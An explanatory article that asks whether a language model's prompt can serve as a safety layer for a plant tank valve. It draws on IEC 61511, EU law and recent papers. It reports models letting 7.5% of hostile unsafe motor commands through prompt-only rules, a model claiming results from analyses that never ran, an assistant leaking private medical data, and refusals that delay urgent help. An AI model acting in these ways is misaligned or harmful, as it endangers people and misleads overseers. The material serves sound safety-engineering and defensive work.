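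A threshold would be hard to apply to the tank using real failures alone. Even a model that failed at ten times the allowed rate would wrongly open the valve only about once in ten years, so the plant would have to base the threshold on regular simulated requests.

The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human involvement keeps operators in practice and gives them a chance to catch errors, but the agencies recognise that people may come to depend on the AI and lose the skills they need when it fails.

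For the tank, a human in the loop would add little protection if that person were the operator confirming their own request. A second person would help more, especially one with a separate level reading, which fits the agencies' advice to train staff to check AI output against other sensors.

TR 5469 is more cautious about human supervision, warning that a person overseeing an AI system may not reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, a self-driving car slows down on black ice, and the driver, who can't see the ice or understand why the car slowed, takes control. A human supervisor therefore needs enough information to judge whether the AI is right, and plant operators can't assume that adding a supervisor always makes the system safer.

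### Security advice and European law

In its 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications, the security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It also says that controls such as checks on a user's permissions should work outside the model, in a predictable way that someone can audit.

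This advice isn't binding and doesn't concern functional safety. A company could follow it and still have no protection against an honest operator's mistake. But it does apply when the tank's prompt contains a rule about who may open the valve. The software should check the operator's authority before the request reaches the equipment, regardless of the model's output.

European law regulates products instead of recommending techniques. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, allows safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but an outside body must take part in assessing them, so the manufacturer can't certify them on its own. Under the text as corrected after adoption, the regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

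It is debatable whether a prompted model with fixed weights has self-evolving behaviour. A manufacturer could point out that the model learns nothing after delivery, but a regulator could reply that its behaviour came from machine learning and that supplier updates will change it. Even if the manufacturer won that argument, the machine would still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements.

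The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A model that can open the tank's valve could meet the second criterion even if the plant claims no risk reduction from its prompt. Calling the model an assistant would not necessarily keep it out of this category. Depending on the product and its use, the classification can bring legal duties such as risk management and human oversight, but it doesn't entitle the plant to claim any risk reduction from the prompt.

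## What can carry the safety function, and what is left for the prompt?

The tank's engineers can still use a language model if they stop relying on it to keep the valve closed. The model can propose an action, but something else must allow or block it. Taukoor and colleagues recommend a fixed sequence: translate the request into a proposed change, read the machine's state from a trusted source, check every rule that applies, and then allow or deny the change.

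### From a typed request to a moving valve

Suppose an operator types "the batch is short, top up the tank". The model turns this into a structured command that names a device and an action, such as "inlet valve, open". The program that receives the command discards anything not in this form, so a persuasive paragraph has no effect on it.

The program then reads the level directly from the transmitter and ignores any level that the operator or the model mentions. If the level is below the limit, the program sends the command to the valve. Otherwise it blocks the command and returns the reason, which the model can explain to the operator.

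*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines this kind of action check as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

The function makes no call to a language model and changes nothing, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. A reviewer can read the code and test it at 89.9 and 90.1 per cent. In that paper's software, if the check crashes, the command goes through, because the developers didn't want faulty checks to block legitimate work. In a plant, a crash, a missing reading or a command the program can't interpret should instead leave the valve closed.

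The check covers only commands that pass through it. Someone could still open the valve from a control panel or an engineer's laptop, so Taukoor and colleagues keep independent interlocks behind the check. A level switch at the tank could cut power to the valve's actuator when the level exceeds 90 per cent, and a spring would then hold the valve closed no matter who sent the command.

### A gate tested with 200 unsafe commands

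*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a software gate for motor commands at an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Language models there run data-analysis software and can move the motors that position equipment. Before any motor command is sent, ordinary code checks the target position, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of any continuous movement.

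The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the right response was to refuse, and gave them to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, using a simulated motor controller. Across all 200 trials, no unsafe command got past the checks. When the rules appeared only in a safety prompt of about 700 tokens, 15 unsafe commands (7.5 per cent) got through, with at least one from every model. Nine of the 15 moved a motor too far in a single step and four had targets outside the allowed range, mistakes that a line of code can catch by comparing two numbers.

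By the zero-failure rule, 200 clean trials alone would support only the claim that the failure probability is below 1.5 per cent. The code is better evidence, because it treats a given command the same way whichever model wrote it. The trials mainly confirm that commands could not bypass the checks. They can't show that the five rules cover every dangerous movement. For example, two motors could each stay within their own limits and still drive two parts into each other. The 7.5 per cent isn't a PFD for ordinary use, since the scenarios were deliberately hostile and each model was tested on each one only once.

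Tripathi and colleagues also found models reporting results, including file sizes, from analyses that had never run. Their software now delivers a result only if the analysis tool ran. A plant should likewise rely on its instruments rather than on a model's statement that it has checked the level or closed the valve.

### Where the rules come from

One comparison is enough for the tank, but advice during a plant upset needs more checks. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's advice into a structured record that includes the proposed action, the evidence for it, the model's authority and a way to reverse the action. The record must then pass five gates.

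| Gate | What the evaluator checks | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and fits the plant's description | The named valve exists |
| T1 | The evidence is valid and current | The level comes from a working transmitter |
| T2 | The record addresses the relevant hazard | It recognises that the tank could overflow |
| T3 | Authority, procedure and preconditions allow the action | This operator may open the valve at this level |
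| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable over a set period | The level will stay below the limit |

A record that fails any gate gets no score, so a correct diagnosis or a good explanation can't make up for a forbidden action. Advice to wait, verify a reading or refer the decision to someone senior can pass every gate. The model can't gain authority by claiming that the situation requires it.

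ADMITBench assesses advice offline and doesn't control a plant. The first release covers a reactor and a distillation column, both described by the same project team. Misra and colleagues say a poor description of the plant can produce misleading verdicts. They present the framework as an aid to engineering review, not a safety certificate.

Engineers still need a way to find the rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method associated with Leveson's work. Developers list the people a system affects, what those people value, how they could lose it, and which system behaviours could cause the loss. They turn each behaviour into a requirement, then into an exact rule about which data may go where or the order in which tools must be called. Software outside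 the agent enforces the rules by blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing safe ones and asking a person about the rest.

At the tank, the loss is an overflow. Opening the valve when the level is above 90 per cent can cause it, and so can leaving the valve open after a legitimate start, which the prompt can't prevent. The analysis would therefore add a rule that the valve must close before the level reaches 90 per cent. The level switch that cuts power to the valve would enforce both this rule and the one against opening the valve above 90 per cent.

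Doshi and colleagues tested their idea on a formal model of a calendar assistant. An analysis tool searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length and found leaks of private data without the rules, but none with them. They had not yet built the software to enforce such rules on a working agent. They also accept that some high-stakes settings may call for very little autonomy or no agent.

### Wrong rules and old readings

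An action check enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. A check that keeps the inlet closed would also withhold cooling water if the inlet supplied it. In *MetaAct* (2026), a language model drafts rules and software compiles them into fixed checks. The paper limits its guarantee to the constraint that each check represents, so failures the rules don't cover can still happen.

Testing a check against its own rules won't reveal such gaps. In the Singapore study, a simple program that applied the machine rules got all 50 cases right, but those rules had also determined the right answers. Taukoor and colleagues therefore treat the perfect score as proof that the program had enough information, not as independent evidence of safety. They also gave every model complete and current readings, so their results don't show how the models perform with old or partial readings.

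If another pipe is also filling the tank, the check needs a lower limit to allow for a reading that is out of date by the time the valve moves:

limit for the check = 90 − rate of rise × (age of the reading + time for the valve to act)

The check must block the command at 87 per cent and above if the level can rise 3 percentage points a minute, a reading can be 40 seconds old, and the valve takes 20 seconds to act.

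*LEASH* (2026) deals with a similar delay in robots. Letting go of an object may be safe when a movement begins and unsafe by the time the robot reaches that step, so a review before the movement starts isn't enough. The policy is also hard to write as fixed rules, because LEASH's gates have to judge what the robot's cameras show. In early tests, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per judgement, and a task needed ten or more, adding over three minutes of waiting. LEASH uses a learned model that returns a safety score instead of free text. This gate still has its own error rate, and claiming safety credit for it in a plant would require the same kinds of evidence as for a prompt.

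### When a perfect guard is impossible

Some policies can't have a perfect check, however good the engineering is. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, November 2026) proves which policies can have one. It treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes all others. If a model can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide, for every output, whether the policy forbids it.

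If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, someone with a perfect guard can find out whether a text is forbidden by searching through prompts and random choices until a combination makes the model produce that text, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every text, so the search and the guard together are the algorithm. If no such algorithm exists, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts, so a guard that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many harmless ones.

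"Never write a program that would open the valve" is a policy of this kind. Someone can write a program that runs an unrelated computation and opens the valve only if the computation finishes. A perfect guard would have to determine whether every such computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

But a monitor can let the program run and stop it just before it opens the valve. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact when the violation is a specified action, provided the monitor sees every action and can stop it. This is a mathematical reason to put the check at the valve rather than judge the text that leads there. The tank's rule is easy to decide because it compares two numbers.

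Guards can be useful despite the theorem. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still make very few mistakes in practice, because most of those texts may never appear. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, but no general method can construct one for every maximum length.

### Harm done by words

The text of medical advice can itself cause harm, and there is no physical device, such as a valve, between the advice and the patient who acts on it. Amer and colleagues' theorem about readers assumes someone who carries out any encoded program perfectly, which no patient does, so they don't prove that harmful advice is undecidable. In practice, nobody has an exact test for harmful advice. The same advice, such as "You can wait until Monday", may be right for one patient and fatal for another, depending on facts that the software often doesn't have.

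A hospital can turn some of this advice into actions that code can check. If the model has to enter a dose in a separate field, a program can compare it with limits for the drug and the patient's weight, and a dispensing cabinet can stay locked if the dose is outside those limits. The hospital could also restrict the model to answers that clinicians have already approved. Code can check exactly whether an answer is on the approved list, but the model could still give one that is wrong for the patient.

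Controls on information can prevent other harms. In Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. The booking clashes with a work meeting, and the assistant discloses the appointment when it emails a colleague to reschedule. A filter that reads the email might not recognise the leak. A rule that blocks private data from emails to outsiders works however the email is worded, but someone must first label the data correctly.

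These measures leave a gap for open-ended advice, where blocking more text doesn't always make patients safer. An assistant that refuses to discuss chest pain may delay an urgent call for help. Amer and colleagues suggest that such policies state a tolerated error rate for a specified mix of uses and a specified adversary. A prompt may be one of the main controls here, but the provider could then claim only a measured error rate, with no interlock as a backup. If that rate is too high for the possible harm, the advice should go through a clinician or the provider shouldn't offer the service.

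### What the prompt can still do at the tank

The prompt can reduce the number of hazardous commands that reach the interlock. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* estimates how often human error starts an accident by multiplying the number of tasks a year by the error probability. For the tank, this gives the ten hazardous requests a year used earlier. If the prompt cuts wrongly proposed openings to a quarter, 2.5 hazardous commands a year will reach the interlock.

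The safety instruction achieved roughly that with out-of-range values in the Singapore study, but it did much less against requests to bypass a protection. The tank's factor could therefore be anywhere from 1 to well above 4, depending on what operators ask.

A prompt can also deal with situations that no rule covers. A model told not to start the mixer if anyone might be inside could notice a worrying phrase in a technician's message and ask about it. Anyone inside should still carry the only key to the mixer's power supply, so that the mixer can't start even if the model misses the phrase.

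Operators may come to depend on this help. The fuel-storage guidance warns about staff who rely on an "assist" function to know when to act. If the tank's operators stopped checking the level and hazardous requests doubled to 20 a year, the prompt could hide the change because the model would refuse most of them. The plant should therefore count the hazardous requests that operators make as well as the commands that reach the interlock.

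### Why credit for a control system stops at 10

IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction credited to an ordinary control system at a factor of 10, which stops plants from claiming a safety integrity level (SIL) for equipment they haven't built as a safety system. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the standard, explains in a Kenexis podcast that plants can't claim the full factor of 10 automatically. The equipment must be capable of it, and the plant must document and test the safeguard, protect it from tampering and manage changes to it.

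In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal concedes that the lowest failure rate the standard lets plants assume for control systems, about one dangerous failure in ten years, is pessimistic. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year, far more than most plants see. He defends the limit partly because staff often change control systems without a formal review, or leave a loop in manual. Published figures can also look better than the limit. A corrected table that AIChE issued for the LOPA textbook lists PFDs of 0.1 to 0.01 for control systems, but the book's calculations use 0.1.

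A plant can't always claim even a factor of 10. It may claim at most one further layer in the control system if that system caused the problem, and at most two if something else did. Each layer must be independent of the cause and of the other layer. In Marszal's view, this generally means separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices, with only the central processor shared. A standby controller doesn't count as independent of the main one, so a standby copy of the model wouldn't either.

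These rules could exclude the tank's prompt. The fuel-storage guidance counts operators who carry out normal control as part of the control system. An analyst could therefore treat a mistaken request as a failure of that system, which would allow credit for at most one layer. The simplest approach in the guidance, which some companies follow, gives no credit in such cases.

The guidance also says that procedures can't be protection layers on their own, because they can't detect a hazard or act on one. The same is true of the prompt's text. The guidance treats operators' checks of their own work as part of their basic reliability. By analogy, telling the model to "check the level twice" wouldn't create a second layer.

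### Finishing the tank calculation

The engineers add an independent interlock with a PFD of 0.001. It has its own level switch and cuts power to the inlet valve, while the existing trip, with its PFD of 0.01, shuts off the supply upstream. They assume that the model opens the valve on every hazardous request:

10 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year

This is one overflow in 10,000 years, which meets the target with no credit for the prompt. The table compares it with the alternatives.

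| Protection | Calculation | Overflow frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trip alone | 10 × 0.01 | Once in 10 years |
| Trip, and the prompt with the maximum credit | 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 100 years |
| Trip, and an action check in the ordinary control system | 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 | Once in 100 years |
| Trip and independent interlock | 10 × 0.001 × 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Trip and interlock, if the prompt stops three hazardous requests in four | 2.5 × 0.001 × 0.01 | Once in 40,000 years |

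An action check in the ordinary control system gets no more credit than the prompt, although its code is far easier to verify. To claim a failure probability of 0.001 per demand, which falls in SIL 1 at ten demands a year, the plant must build the interlock as a safety system. If the interlock as a whole had 0.02 hidden failures a year, technicians would have to test it about every five weeks to reach 0.001.

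The result also depends on the interlock and the trip failing independently. If a single fault, such as foam that causes a false reading in both level switches, disabled them together on one hazardous request in 100,000, the overflow frequency would double to once in 5,000 years. The two devices are credited with a combined risk reduction factor of 100,000. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* says the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 treats a factor of 10,000 or more from instruments as a special case, however the plant divides it between systems. The engineers might therefore replace some of the instrumented protection with something mechanical, such as an overflow pipe to a second tank.

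The last row of the table shows extra margin. If hazardous requests doubled to 20 a year and the prompt still stopped three in four, the tank would overflow once in 20,000 years. The plant shouldn't rely on this margin to test the interlock less often, because the next version of the model or a new display could suddenly remove it.

### Conditions for a small credit

A plant without such an interlock might still argue for a risk reduction factor of up to 10 for the model and its prompt, perhaps where an overflow would only waste product. An assessor could reasonably ask it to show that:

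- The hazardous request comes from outside the model, and the control system's one or two permitted layers aren't already in use.
- The model's level reading comes from a transmitter that the trip doesn't use, and a fault in that transmitter can't cause the hazardous request.
- Outsiders can't put text into the model's input.
- The model, prompt, settings and software stay fixed, and any change cancels the credit until the new version has passed fresh tests.
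- The model has passed enough independent, realistic tests to support a PFD of 0.1.
- Ordinary code supplies the level reading, and the valve stays closed if the reading or the model's answer is missing.
- The plant logs every hazardous request and withdraws the credit if the model fails too often.

The plant could check a claim this modest against its own records. At ten hazardous requests a year, a PFD of 0.1 means about one wrong opening a year, which would appear in the trip's records and the valve log. Over three years, the model would receive about 30 hazardous requests. If it refused them all and nothing changed in that time, the zero-failure rule would support a PFD below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.
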